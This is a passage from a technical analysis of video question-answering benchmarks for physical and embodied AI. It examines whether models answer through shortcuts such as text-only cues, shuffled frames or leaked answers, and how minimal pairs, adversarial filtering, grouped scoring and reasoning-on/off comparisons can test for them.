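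Across the 78 benchmarks with complete results at this level, adding one frame raised the text-only score by a median of only 3.3 points. The single-frame score came within five points of the reference model's score on eight benchmarks, while the caption score did so on 23.

A model that reads captions instead of watching the video still has a record of events in order and may have to reason about it, as Claude Opus 5 seems to have done with the drone. When captions are enough to answer the questions, the benchmark does not require fine visual perception, but it may still require reasoning.

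### Shuffled and shortened video

In one MVBench question, the model must predict what a person will do next by choosing from four actions, such as closing a box or tidying up a blanket. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered correctly whether the frames were in sequence or in random order.

Song and colleagues ran both order tests on 51 benchmarks. Models kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy when the frames were shuffled, and 78% when they saw only a continuous tenth of the video. These percentages make the losses look small because guessing also keeps part of the score. On four-option questions, a model that scored 60% with the full video would keep 42% of that score by guessing. If it kept 96% of its score, it would get 57.6%, and its margin over chance would shrink from 35 to 32.6 percentage points. Even allowing for guessing, frame order made little difference on the typical benchmark.

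High accuracy on shuffled frames is a problem only if the benchmark is supposed to test temporal order. A model should still be able to tell whether a box fits on a shelf when the frames are shuffled. Among 15 benchmarks whose papers claim to test temporal reasoning, accuracy stayed above 90% of its original level on six, which counts against the claim. But seven of the 15 had withstood every earlier attack, and shuffling the frames reduced accuracy by at least a quarter on six of those seven.

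A model given shuffled frames can also reach the answer by using physical common sense to work out their original order. In a video of someone making tea, for example, the cup is empty before it is full.

### How PAI-Bench-U holds up

Zhou and colleagues tested their benchmark, PAI-Bench-U, for two of these shortcuts. Accuracy fell to the level of random guessing without frames, and with one frame it was well below the accuracy with 32. They concluded that the benchmark is unbiased and requires an understanding of events over time.

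The best text-only reader in Song and colleagues' study scored 34.2%, about three points below the chance rate of 37.0%, a difference within the margin of error. They report it as nine points above chance because they set chance at 25%, as if every question had four options. With chance corrected, their result agrees with Zhou and colleagues'. They also tested newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5. PAI-Bench-U has so far avoided the decline seen on VideoMME.

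The 34.2% figure warrants some caution. In the same audit, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 26% on PAI-Bench-U without video, 11 points below chance, and 43% with 32 frames. Zhou and colleagues measured 56.8% for that model with only 16 frames. The scoring program may have failed to recognise some answers, and if it did so for the stronger models too, their true text-only accuracy would be higher. An average at chance can also result from a shortcut raising accuracy in one collection while accuracy in another is below chance, so text-only accuracy is more useful when reported for each collection.

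Accuracy was 49.7% with a single frame, compared with 60.7% for the reference model with 32 frames. This 11-point drop supports Zhou and colleagues' finding, but the single-frame result was still 12.7 points above guessing, more than half of the reference model's 23.7-point margin. The single-frame test also used the middle frame. For a question about whether a robot has finished its task, the last frame would be the obvious one to try, and it might give higher accuracy.

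On PAI-Bench-U, answers based on separate frame captions were only 42.6% correct. Song and colleagues also had Qwen3-VL-8B describe each whole video in order, and answers based on those descriptions were 56.1% correct. That is within five points of the reference model, so the benchmark would have broken if they had counted the descriptions as an attack, but they did not include them in any of the five levels. A paragraph of text therefore seems to preserve much of what these questions test, at least for a model as capable as Claude Opus 5.

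The table compares PAI-Bench-U with three other entries on physical understanding. All figures are points above the chance level that Song and colleagues used. That level is too low for PAI-Bench-U and probably for PhysicalAI.

| Benchmark | Options | Text | Other questions | Frame or captions | Shuffled or shortened | Reference model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAI-Bench-U | 6 | 9 | 10 | 25 | 25 | 36 | Survives |
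| PhysicalAI | 7 | 9 | 13 | 23 | – | 36 | Survives |
| ContPhy | 3 | 3 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 25 | Survives |
| IntPhys 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 7 | Breaks at frame level |

PhysicalAI looks like a copy of PAI-Bench-U. Both have 1,214 questions, both entries cite Zhou and colleagues' paper, and the two samples of about 300 questions have 191 in common. PhysicalAI's survival is therefore not independent support.

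The duplication also shows how much leaked answers can raise a score. A program that copied answers from the other benchmarks, PhysicalAI included, scored 57 points above chance on PAI-Bench-U. With only the rest of PAI-Bench-U to learn from, the best attacker gained 11.7 points. If Song and colleagues measured that gain from 25%, the attacker did about as well as guessing, but if they measured it from the true chance level, some questions do help answer others. Brown and colleagues' test would settle this, and it took only 36 minutes on one processor for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench.

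ContPhy, which covers materials such as liquids and cloth, most clearly requires vision of the four benchmarks. Models given only text scored 33.1% and models given frame captions scored 33.7%, so the captions barely helped. One frame raised accuracy to 47.2%, and the full set of frames raised it to 55.8%. Short sentences may be a poor way to describe how a liquid moves.

IntPhys 2 tests whether models notice violations of basic physics in synthetic scenes. It is the only one of the four benchmarks that breaks, but shortcuts are hardly the reason, since they gain only two points at that level. The reference model scored just 57%, where chance is 50%, so an attacker has very little to match. When the same model answered 298 questions with and without the video, it got 118 right only with the video and 103 right only without it. The video changed many answers but raised accuracy only slightly,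 so a small fall in accuracy when testers withhold the video does not show that the model ignored it.

### Newer benchmarks break earlier

Without seeing a single frame, an attacker can break five of the 26 benchmarks released through 2024 (19%) and 30 of the 89 released in 2025 and 2026 (34%). The answer options alone are enough to break about 15% of each group. The difference comes from the next two levels, question text and other test questions, which break 17 more of the newer benchmarks and one more of the older ones.

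Song and colleagues suspect that language models make recent benchmarks easier to answer without the video, because designers now use them to write or polish questions. If a model bases a question on what usually happens in videos, another model may be able to answer it on the same basis. Leaked test data is a less likely explanation, since older benchmarks have had longer to leak.

The data suggest a trend but don't establish it. With only 26 older benchmarks, the 95% range for the 14-point difference runs from about −4 to +33. The cause is also uncertain, because newer benchmarks differ from older ones in subject and difficulty as well as in who wrote them.

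### After the known shortcuts are gone

Strong models still do well when testers remove the questions that shortcuts can answer. Song and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check the answers against the frames, then kept the 840 questions that were hardest for the screening models. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could choose frames and process them with software, scored 79.3% with the video and 18.7% without it. Human volunteers scored 55.0%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 9.5%, but this may partly reflect the screening, which used that model and so left few questions it could answer easily.

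This result shows that a model's ability to exploit shortcuts is no evidence that it depends on them. It does not show how well agents handle PAI-Bench-U, because none of the 840 questions comes from the four physical benchmarks in the table.

An audit like this gives a lower bound on exploitability, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Stronger attackers may exploit a benchmark that current ones cannot, and no attacker in the audit had sound or subtitles. Even stronger attackers would not reveal a shortcut that works on the complete video, such as the open-gripper rule from the last section, because all five levels withhold or damage some of the evidence. A model using that rule would lose accuracy under these attacks much as a careful reasoner would. Detecting the shortcut requires a different kind of question, such as a pair of nearly identical videos in which the gripper opens both times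 but the sponge lands in the drawer only once.

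## How to build questions that shortcuts cannot answer

Designers can block shortcuts through how they word questions, which questions they keep, which videos they use or how they score answers. NVIDIA relied mostly on wording and question selection, so its claim that the benchmark requires reasoning "by construction" depends on how well those two methods block shortcuts.

### Writing and editing by hand

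For the embodied half, *Cosmos-Reason1* describes a single question format shared by all six collections. Without a shared format, the wording could give away the answer. For example, if questions about finished tasks happened to begin "Has the robot put the cup away?" and questions about unfinished tasks began "Did the robot manage to put the cup away?", a model could answer from the verb alone. But a shared format repeats the same templates, and Brown and colleagues found that models can learn the usual answer to a template, so designers also need to balance the answers within each one.

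NVIDIA sorted descriptions into atomic actions, coarser subtasks and overall goals to keep the options at a fixed level of detail. This mainly prevents a question from having more than one correct option, but it also stops an option from standing out by being unusually detailed. The benchmark therefore cannot test whether a model can choose a useful level of detail, which a robot's planner has to do.

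Editors then made similar options more distinct by hand, changed questions that a reader could answer from the text, and made the answers depend on the whole clip instead of its opening frames. The near-chance scores in later text-only tests suggest that this worked, but editors can remove only the clues they notice, and the work is slow. NVIDIA's reinforcement-learning data includes 1,092 embodied questions that needed similar checking, compared with 24,079 questions that software generated from image puzzles, reversed clips and simulations.

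### Filtering with a model

Designers can also use adversarial filtering, which means testing questions on a model and removing or rewriting any that it answers by a route they want to block. Fu, Yuan and colleagues (April 2026) did this for the 3,200 questions on 800 videos in *Video-MME-v2*. They gave Gemini-3-Pro the text of each question without the video, removed the questions it could solve, and repeated the test after every rewrite. Each question has eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and at least one wrong option fits part of the evidence but contradicts a detail. The process took more than 3,300 hours of human work, or about an hour per question.

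A filter like this can unfairly disadvantage the model used for filtering, along with related models that make similar guesses. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, can each answer 300 of 1,000 questions from the text alone, and 200 of these are the same questions. If the designers filter with A, they remove all 300 that A can answer this way and leave 100 that only B can. Suppose also that each model can answer half of any set of questions by watching the video. On the 700 remaining questions, A scores 50%. B answers 100 from the text and half of the other 600 from the video, so it scores 57%, and its seven-point lead comes entirely from the choice of filter.

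Gemini-3-Pro was used to filter the questions in Video-MME-v2 and was also tested on them. It still came first, so this kind of bias would have made its lead look smaller. The bias is stronger when designers filter on answers given with the video, because they then select questions that the filtering model got wrong. This may have happened to Qwen3-VL-8B in the hard set from Song and colleagues.

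Filtering questions with models from several families spreads the disadvantage across them but discards more good questions, because models sometimes guess correctly. If five models guess independently on an eight-option question, at least one of them is right 49% of the time. Designers can limit the loss by removing only questions that a model answers correctly several times with the options in different orders.

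Filtering for difficulty can also raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and a model answers 80% of the other 970 correctly. If designers keep only the questions where the model's answer is marked wrong, they keep 194 sound questions and probably all 30 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 3% to about 13%.

Another method is to include a wrong option designed to attract models that use shortcuts. *Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (2026) introduces S-MME, a set of 320 questions on videos that last 15 minutes on average. Each question includes a wrong option that looks right to someone who has only read the question or seen one striking moment. A model that takes the shortcut scores below chance, and its choice of that option suggests which shortcut it took. However, S-MME contains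 only questions for which the obvious guess is wrong. In ordinary footage the obvious guess is often right, so a low score may understate how well a model would do in everyday use.

### Minimal pairs

A filter catches only the shortcuts that the filtering model finds, but minimal pairs can block others. A minimal pair is two nearly identical videos with the same question but different correct answers, such as the two gripper clips where the sponge lands in the drawer in only one of them. A shortcut that relies only on what the videos have in common gives the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong.

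*A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili et al., 2025) introduces MVP, a benchmark of about 55,000 questions built this way. Its videos come from nine sources, including first-person recordings, robot data and intuitive-physics tests from cognitive science. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos in a pair.

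Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for the first clip and "no" for the second:

| What the model does | First clip | Second clip | Accuracy per clip | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the difference and says "yes" | Right | Wrong | 50% | 0% |
| Misses the difference and says "no" | Wrong | Right | 50% | 0% |
| Flips a coin for each clip | Right half the time | Right half the time | 50% | 25% |
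| Sees the difference | Right | Right | 100% | 100% |

A model that cannot tell the two clips apart gives the same answer to both, unless its answers vary at random, and so scores zero on the pair, which is worse than guessing. Pair scoring would also clarify GPT-4o's score of exactly 50.0% on NVIDIA's test of forward and reversed clips. On a balanced set, a model that always answers "forward" scores 50%, and one that flips a coin averages 50%, but their pair scores would be 0% and, on average, 25%.

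Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) observed this fall to zero in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal features of video models to classify whether the events in a clip were physically plausible. On pairs adapted from MVP, one probe got 87.3% right. When they replaced each clip with a single frame repeated for its full length, the same probe got none right.

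When Krojer and colleagues released MVP, people scored 92.9% and the best open-source model scored 40.2%, where chance is 25%. Part of the gap comes from the strict scoring, which gives credit only when a model answers correctly for both clips in a pair. A model that answers both clips correctly in 40.2% of pairs and gives the same answer twice in the rest would be right on 70.1% of individual clips.

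The correction for guessing also depends on how a model answers when it is unsure. If it guesses separately on each clip, the know-or-guess formula gives (40.2 − 25) / (100 − 25), so the model solves about 20% of pairs. If it gives both clips the same answer, it cannot get a pair right by luck, so it solves the full 40.2%. Testers should report per-clip accuracy next to the pair score, because it would be about 60% in the first case and 70% in the second.

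Large commercial models have struggled with pairs too. *TimeBlind* (2026) uses videos that share static content and differ only in how events unfold over time. The best of more than 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, distinguished the videos in 48.2% of cases, compared with 98.2% for people. On *Vinoground* (2024), which also targets differences over time, GPT-4o scored about 50% and people about 90%.

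The main difficulty with minimal pairs is finding them. MVP uses existing videos that were matched automatically, according to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, the results page of the Meta laboratory that released the benchmark. Others create the second video by editing the first. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents 1,507 pairs made by playing clips backwards, mirroring them, or joining two segments in opposite orders. These edits are easy to make, but they suit only questions about direction and order, and they can introduce new clues. For example, a model may recognise that a clip is reversed because powder flies upwards. If most of the original clips show things opening, the model can choose "closing" from that clue alone.

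Next-action questions are harder to pair, because designers need two recordings that look almost the same but require different next steps. Even a good pair only prevents a model from relying on cues that both videos share. If the robot arm always withdraws faster after a successful drop, a model can infer success from the arm's speed without locating the sponge.

### Possible and impossible events

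IntPhys 2 uses sets of four clips instead of pairs. In each computer-generated scene, two clips obey basic physics and two break it. The violations concern four principles: hidden objects continue to exist, objects keep their properties, they do not jump from place to place, and they do not pass through one another. The approach comes from infant experiments like the one with the floating object. Because the clips in a scene match closely, a model cannot identify the impossible ones by spotting an odd object or setting. The main set has 253 scenes and 1,012 clips, and Meta FAIR keeps the answers to another 344 videos private.

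IntPhys 2 scores are hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule. When a model judges whether each clip is possible, chance is 50%. *PhiZero* (2026) instead tests whether the model rates a possible clip as more likely than its impossible partner. Chance is still 50%, but the task is easier because one of the two clips is always impossible. Punzo and colleagues give credit for a scene only if both possible clips get higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. There are six ways to choose two clips out of four, so chance is one in six, or 16.7%.

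*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that models often performed at chance on IntPhys 2, while people came close to a perfect score. In the 2026 audit by Song and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash still reached only 57%, where chance was 50%. The best probe in Punzo and colleagues' study got 73.9% of scenes right under the stricter rule, but it had trained on other scenes from the benchmark. With 51 test scenes, the margin of error is also about 12 points. For one of the video models, shuffling the frames did not change the probe's score, so even closely matched clips may contain cues that do not depend on the order of events.

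### Scoring questions in groups

Fu and colleagues ask four related questions about one video and score them together, which avoids the need for matched videos. Some groups test a single skill in different ways. For a fitness video, one question might ask about the order of the exercises and another about the order of movements within one exercise. If a model answers N of the four questions correctly, the group scores (N/4)². One correct answer scores 0.06 instead of 0.25, two score 0.25 instead of 0.5, and three score 0.56 instead of 0.75.

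If a model guesses each answer with probability p of being right, N has a mean of 4p and a variance of 4p(1 − p). Its expected score is:

E[(N/4)²] = p² + p(1 − p)/4

With four options, p is 0.25 and the expected score is 0.0625 + 0.0469, or about 0.11. With the eight options that Video-MME-v2 uses, the expected score is about 0.04.

In other groups, the questions form a chain that leads to a conclusion. If a film character fakes their own death, the model must identify the apparent signs of death, then the details that don't fit, then the purpose of the deception, and finally the conclusion. Scoring stops at the first error, so a model that misses the second question gets no credit for the third and fourth. *RAVEN-Bench* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to aerial video and scores each chain as L/K, where L is the number of correct answers before the first error and K is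 the number of questions. If p is the chance of guessing each answer correctly, a guesser's expected score on a chain of four is (p + p² + p³ + p⁴)/4, or about 0.08 with four options per question.

The next table shows how much lower the grouped score on Video-MME-v2, which combines both kinds of group, is than plain accuracy. The last column shows what the squared-rule formula would give for each accuracy if correct answers were spread independently across questions.

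| Who answered | Accuracy (%) | Grouped score | Expected if answers are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94.9 | 90.7 | 91.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 66.1 | 49.4 | 49.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 61.1 | 42.5 | 43.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 60.5 | 43.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.6 | 37.0 | 37.1 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0 | 9.7 | 10.3 |

Almost all of the fall from accuracy to grouped score comes from the arithmetic of scoring questions in groups, though Fu and colleagues conclude from it that even the best models are inconsistent across related questions. The comparison is rough because the formula does not describe the chains, but scores on the single-skill groups alone are similar (50.8 for Gemini-3-Pro and 37.4 for GPT-5). If a model fully understood some videos and failed completely on others, its grouped score would equal its accuracy. The actual scores suggest that a correct answer to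 one question is a poor predictor of correct answers to the others in its group. The human experts' scores fit the same pattern, so this weakness is hardly specific to AI models.

They also measure robustness by dividing the grouped score by accuracy, which gives 75% for Gemini-3-Pro and 40% for LLaVA-Video-7B. If a model's answers were independent and its accuracy were a, this ratio would be (1 + 3a)/4, so it rises with accuracy even when a model is no more consistent.

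Grouping adds some information. For example, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro overtakes Gemini-3-Flash because its correct answers cluster slightly more. In RAVEN-Bench, Hu and colleagues found that across 26 models, the squared score averaged 16.9 points below plain accuracy and the chain score averaged 21.8 points below. UniRS, a model specialised in aerial and satellite images, had the best grouped scores, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's plain accuracy was 2.6 points higher.

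Chains come closer than the other methods to testing reasoning because they check intermediate conclusions. But they check each one with a separate question, so a model may answer all four correctly without using the first three to reach the fourth, perhaps because it recognises a familiar plot. Fu and colleagues therefore overstate what their scoring does when they write that it "assigns credit only to answers supported by valid reasoning". A model may also misread a detail in the first question, reason soundly about the rest and score zero.

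### Seeing the difference without reasoning about it

Filters, pairs and grouped scores lower g, a model's accuracy without reasoning, by making it harder to succeed by guessing or ignoring the relevant evidence. They don't prevent a model from seeing the answer directly. In the sponge pair, a model that recognises a sponge inside a drawer gets both clips right with no intermediate steps.

The best probe that Punzo and colleagues trained got 95.0% of the adapted MVP pairs right without producing any text, so these pairs do not require written reasoning. The probe had only two attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the clip, on top of a video model that the researchers left unchanged. Its score is not comparable with the 40.2% on the full benchmark, because the probe trained on 2,965 similar pairs and answered only questions about plausibility.

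The probe may also have learned to detect artefacts of how the impossible clips were made. When the researchers retrained it on shuffled labels, its score fell to 10.1%, which they take as evidence against this. But the score would also fall if the probe had relied on a visual flaw found only in impossible clips, because the shuffled labels would no longer match the flaw.

Making the videos in a pair more alike can reduce the need for reasoning, because the answer then depends on one visible detail. Designers could instead hide the outcome. For example, a person in both clips might put a ball under the left of two cups, then swap the cups in one clip and only touch them in the other. To say where the ball is, a model has to combine the ball's starting position with what happened afterwards. However, a person can solve this just by watching the cup that covers the ball, and a model may be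 able to do something similar.

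## Testing whether a question needs reasoning as well as sight

A model needs to see a cooking video to reliably answer "Which hand holds the knife?", but once it has found the knife, there is probably nothing left to work out. A harder question in *MINERVA* (Nagrani, Menon and colleagues, 2025) is how long a woman in another video would take to knead her dough if she worked twice as fast. The model has to find when she starts and stops, subtract one time from the other and halve the result.

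Withholding the video would lower accuracy on both questions, so a text-only test cannot tell them apart. Reasoning dependence can. It is how far accuracy falls when the model must answer without intermediate steps:

reasoning dependence = accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without reasoning

The test runs the same model on the same questions and frames, once with reasoning and once without. The accuracy without reasoning matters as much as the difference between the two runs. If the questions require reasoning "by construction", a model that answers at once should score close to chance. On four-option questions, where chance is 25%, a rise from 60% to 68% would show that reasoning helps, but also that the model can answer many of the questions without it.

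### What else changes between the two runs

Ideally, a comparison of a model's answers with and without reasoning would change only the reasoning. But developers often release separate versions of a model for direct answers and for thinking, so comparing them also compares the effects of different training. When one model does both, the tester still has to change the prompt or a setting, and the model may have been trained more in one mode than in the other.

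Reasoning also makes the output longer, and long outputs can fail for reasons unrelated to the question. In *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding in streaming video, the thinking version of Qwen3.5 used up its budget of 32,000 tokens (pieces of text) without giving an answer letter. *EPIC-Bench* (2026) reports that smaller Qwen3-VL models fell into repetitive loops when the output limit was tight. If a script marks these responses wrong, it counts the model's failure to finish as a loss from reasoning.

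Token limits are a poor measure of how much a model reasons. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 with thinking limits of 32,000 and 4,000 tokens per request. When writing its first robot programs, the model used a median of 17,800 tokens in total under the larger limit and 18,600 under the smaller one, because individual requests rarely came near either limit.

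Switching thinking off may not stop the reasoning, since a model can still reason in its ordinary reply. *S1Arena-MM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by reading the probability of each option at the point where the answer would begin, before the model writes anything. To test the model with thinking on, it lets the model think for up to 2,048 tokens, cuts that same thinking at several lengths and reads the probabilities again. A little thinking can lower scores compared with none, and DiffusionGemma lost more than 13 points on video with a limit of 128 tokens.

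### The comparison on PAI-Bench-U

Zhou and colleagues ran five models on PAI-Bench-U with more and less reasoning. They turned thinking mode on or off for the four Qwen3-VL models and compared minimal with medium effort for GPT-5.

| Model | Less reasoning (%) | More reasoning (%) | Change, all questions | Change, common sense | Change, embodied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.8 | 57.3 | +0.5 | +2.0 | −1.0 |
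| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59.5 | 57.3 | −2.2 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.0 | 61.0 | −1.0 | +0.8 | −2.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 64.7 | 63.7 | −1.0 | +1.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.8 | +8.0 | +7.5 | +8.5 |

The largest Qwen3-VL model scored 64.7% with thinking off, compared with 37.0% for chance. Unless the model wrote out its reasoning steps anyway, this result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the questions necessitate reasoning, at least if reasoning means written steps.

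Whether the changes are larger than sampling error depends on how many individual results changed. Suppose thinking corrects b wrong answers and spoils c right ones, out of n questions. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Qwen3-VL-235B scored 3.4 points lower with thinking on the 610 embodied questions, a net loss of 21 answers. If thinking corrected 20 answers and spoiled 41, the margin of error is 2.5 points and the loss is probably real. If it corrected 60 and spoiled 81, the margin is 3.8 points and the loss could be chance. The published averages fit both cases, so telling them apart requires a paired test, which counts corrected and spoiled answers separately. By the same formula, the 2.2-point overall loss of Qwen3-VL-30B exceeds its margin only if thinking changed the result on fewer than about 15% of questions.

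GPT-5's gain does not have this problem, because even in the least favourable case its two scores allow, the margin would be 4.6 points, well below 8.0.

All four Qwen3-VL models did worse on the embodied half with thinking turned on. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Even if thinking had no effect, four independent results would all go the same way one time in eight, and these results aren't independent, because the models had similar training and answered the same questions.

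### Missed details or nothing to infer

Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning in text cannot recover a visual detail the model has missed. Results from other benchmarks fit this explanation. In OVO-S-Bench, a judge model sorted thinking models' wrong reasoning traces by type of error. For three model families, 60% to 80% of those traces either cited nothing visible or described a spatial relation that the frames did not show.

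Subtitles provide another check, because they turn some of the evidence into text. *Video-MME-v2* reports that, with the same questions and frame count, the thinking versions of six Qwen3.5 models beat the direct versions by 4.8 to 7.0 points with subtitles but by only 2.4 to 4.3 points without them. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B scored 1.6 points higher than the direct version with subtitles and 0.5 points lower without them.

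The alternative explanation is that many of the questions, like the one about the knife, test only perception, so reasoning does not help. This is plausible for RoboVQA, where Qwen3-VL-235B, with thinking off, nearly matched people. It is less plausible for BridgeData V2, where the same model chose the robot's next action correctly only 42.0% of the time. The explanation also does not account for GPT-5's gain of 8.5 points on the embodied half.

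Each explanation could be true of some questions. To find out which applies, testers could give the model an accurate written description of each clip and compare its accuracy with and without reasoning. If reasoning failed to help only because the model missed details in the clip, it should start to help. If the questions only require perception, the description should raise accuracy but reasoning should still add nothing.

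### Prompts that ask for steps

Nagrani and colleagues designed each of MINERVA's 1,515 five-option questions to need several steps. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 256 frames and a transcript, and changed only the instructions. Accuracy was 46.5% with a prompt for a direct answer and 51.2% with a prompt to reason step by step. That gain exceeds its margin of error unless the change of prompt altered whether the model was correct on about nine in ten questions. Adding their grading criteria to the prompt raised accuracy to 53.5%, so accuracy depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on whether it asks for reasoning.

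They also switched thinking on and off in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Thinking added 1.6 points with 256 frames, 3.7 with 512 and 2.3 with 1,024. The largest gain came at 512 frames, which doesn't fit their conclusion that thinking helps more as the number of frames increases. The 3.7-point gain is probably real. The 1.6-point gain amounts to only 24 questions, and could be chance if thinking changed the result on more than about a tenth of all the questions.

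Step-by-step prompts have helped with embodied questions too. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, introduced ERQA, a set of 400 multiple-choice questions about images of robots, hands and household scenes. All five models tested improved when the prompt asked for reasoning, with gains ranging from 3.2 points for GPT-4o-mini to 10.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Qwen3-VL losses on PAI-Bench-U therefore don't show that written reasoning is useless for embodied questions in general. However, ERQA uses still images, so there are no brief movements for models to miss.

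In other tests, asking for steps slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary video questions. *VideoAuto-R1* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that other researchers had trained specifically to reason about video. Each model answered the same questions twice with the same weights, once with short responses (4 to 18 tokens on average) and once with longer ones (126 to 386). With the longer responses, all three scored 0.3 to 2.1 points lower on VideoMME and 1.0 to 3.4 points higher on VideoMMMU. The questions they got right only with longer responses were typically about maths or physics, such as lectures with derivations on a blackboard. On perceptual questions, the models tended to describe the video at length and then give the answer they would have given anyway.

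### Questions that gain from a larger thinking budget

*VideoReasonBench* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) was designed to test models with questions that require both the video and reasoning. Each of its 240 videos shows a series of operations on something visible only at the start or the end. In one type, numbered tiles appear on a board, a mask then covers the numbers, and the tiles slide around. At the first level of questions the model must recall the moves, at the second it must work out the hidden arrangement, and at the third it must predict what further moves would do to that arrangement.

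They varied the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash on this benchmark and four older ones, and separately removed the video.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with video (%) | Accuracy without video (%) | Gain from larger thinking budget (points) | Average tokens written with no thinking budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | 79.6 | 40.2 | Under 2.5 | Tens |
| VideoMME | 71.5 | 45.6 | Under 2.5 | Tens |
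| MMVU | 70.3 | 44.8 | Under 2.5 | 183 |
| VideoMMMU | 68.7 | 49.7 | Under 2.5 | 1,537 |
| VideoReasonBench | 27.4 | 1.0 | About 9 | 1,860 |

Among the older benchmarks, TempCompass scores fall the most when the video is removed, yet they gain little from thinking, so a benchmark can depend on sight without depending much on reasoning. The last column shows that on VideoMMMU the model wrote more than 1,500 tokens even with thinking off. The comparison was therefore between two ways of reasoning, and the small gain does not show that the questions need no reasoning. The VideoReasonBench comparison has the same flaw, so the gain over an immediate answer might be larger than nine points.

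Thinking also helped most on the questions that need the least inference, contrary to what the design implies. It nearly doubled accuracy at recalling the order of the moves, from 22.5% to 44.6%, but raised accuracy at predicting a future arrangement only from 8.8% to 13.8%, and at choosing moves to reach a target only from 7.1% to 9.6%. The model may use its thinking to list the moves so that it doesn't lose track of them. At the higher levels, one misread move is enough to make the answer wrong, however good the reasoning that follows.

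Later studies find that the effect of thinking varies with the task and the model. *PerceptionComp* (2026), whose questions combine several visual conditions, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash improved steadily as its thinking budget rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares 12 open models with and without thinking on 13 tasks. Thinking raised accuracy by 0.9 points on average, with gains of more than two points on four tasks and losses of more than two on three.

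*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) tested two models on the same 15 embodied benchmarks. Accuracy rose with the thinking budget for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained for embodied reasoning, but hardly changed for the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash. Someone who tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash would have concluded that reasoning helps little on these questions. The benefit of reasoning therefore depends on both the model and the questions, so benchmark developers need to test several models to draw conclusions about the questions alone.

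The need for reasoning can even vary between clips that share a question. *EVAThink* (2026) trained a model to decide whether to think, then gave it 200 pairs of clips. Each pair contained an original video and a section cut closely around the evidence, with the same question and answer for both. The model chose to think on 83% of the originals and 22% of the cut versions. This shows when the model thought, which may differ from when it needed to.

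### When reasoning brings no gain

A question can require many reasoning steps and still show no gain from more thinking, because the model fails to see what happens in the video. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*, wrote 1,500 questions that require tracking changes through a whole video, such as which cup hides an object after several swaps. People scored 90.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4% at a low thinking level and 43.9% at a high one, and Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 33.2% to 28.2% with thinking on. But on several simple tasks that the researchers could transcribe event by event, models given the text instead of the video were almost always right, so they could do the reasoning once they had the events.

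Predicting physical outcomes may be a similar case. Lin and colleagues used balanced yes/no questions, for which chance is 50%, about whether objects will touch and whether a car is at risk of a collision. No model scored above 61% when answering immediately, and none scored above 58% on either task when thinking first, at any budget. With scores this low, the questions are not too easy to need reasoning.

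Gains and losses can also offset each other in an average. *TempCloze* (2026) tests whether models can identify the missing middle of a video. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B scored 14.5 points higher than the direct version at matching the timing, but 26.3 points lower at matching the content and 37.5 points lower at matching how events progress.

Finally, a model can carry out intermediate steps internally without writing them down. Lin and colleagues had models play a suite of games from screenshots. Qwen3.8-27B made 8.1% progress when it chose moves without writing and 28.0% with thinking on, at an average of 1,636 tokens per decision. Three models that developers had built from it and trained to decide without writing made between 22.0% and 33.3%. They may have learned to do the same reasoning internally, or they may have learned which moves usually work. Either way, the games appear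 to need much less written reasoning when the test uses these models instead of the original.

### When reasoning brings a gain

A gain shows that the model did better when it wrote more, but not that the content of the trace was responsible. Each token gives the model another round of computation, which might help regardless of the token's content. A request for steps may also make the model follow the question's wording more closely. Only tests that alter the trace can show whether the answer depends on the trace's content.

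Reasoning may also improve guesswork, since a model that reasons can eliminate more wrong options. Testers can check for this by also comparing accuracy with and without reasoning when the video is withheld. Suppose reasoning raises accuracy from 60% to 68% with the video, and from 38% to 44% without it. Up to six of the eight points might then come from better guesses, so the gain would be weak evidence that the model reasoned about what it saw.

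### What to report before claiming that questions force reasoning

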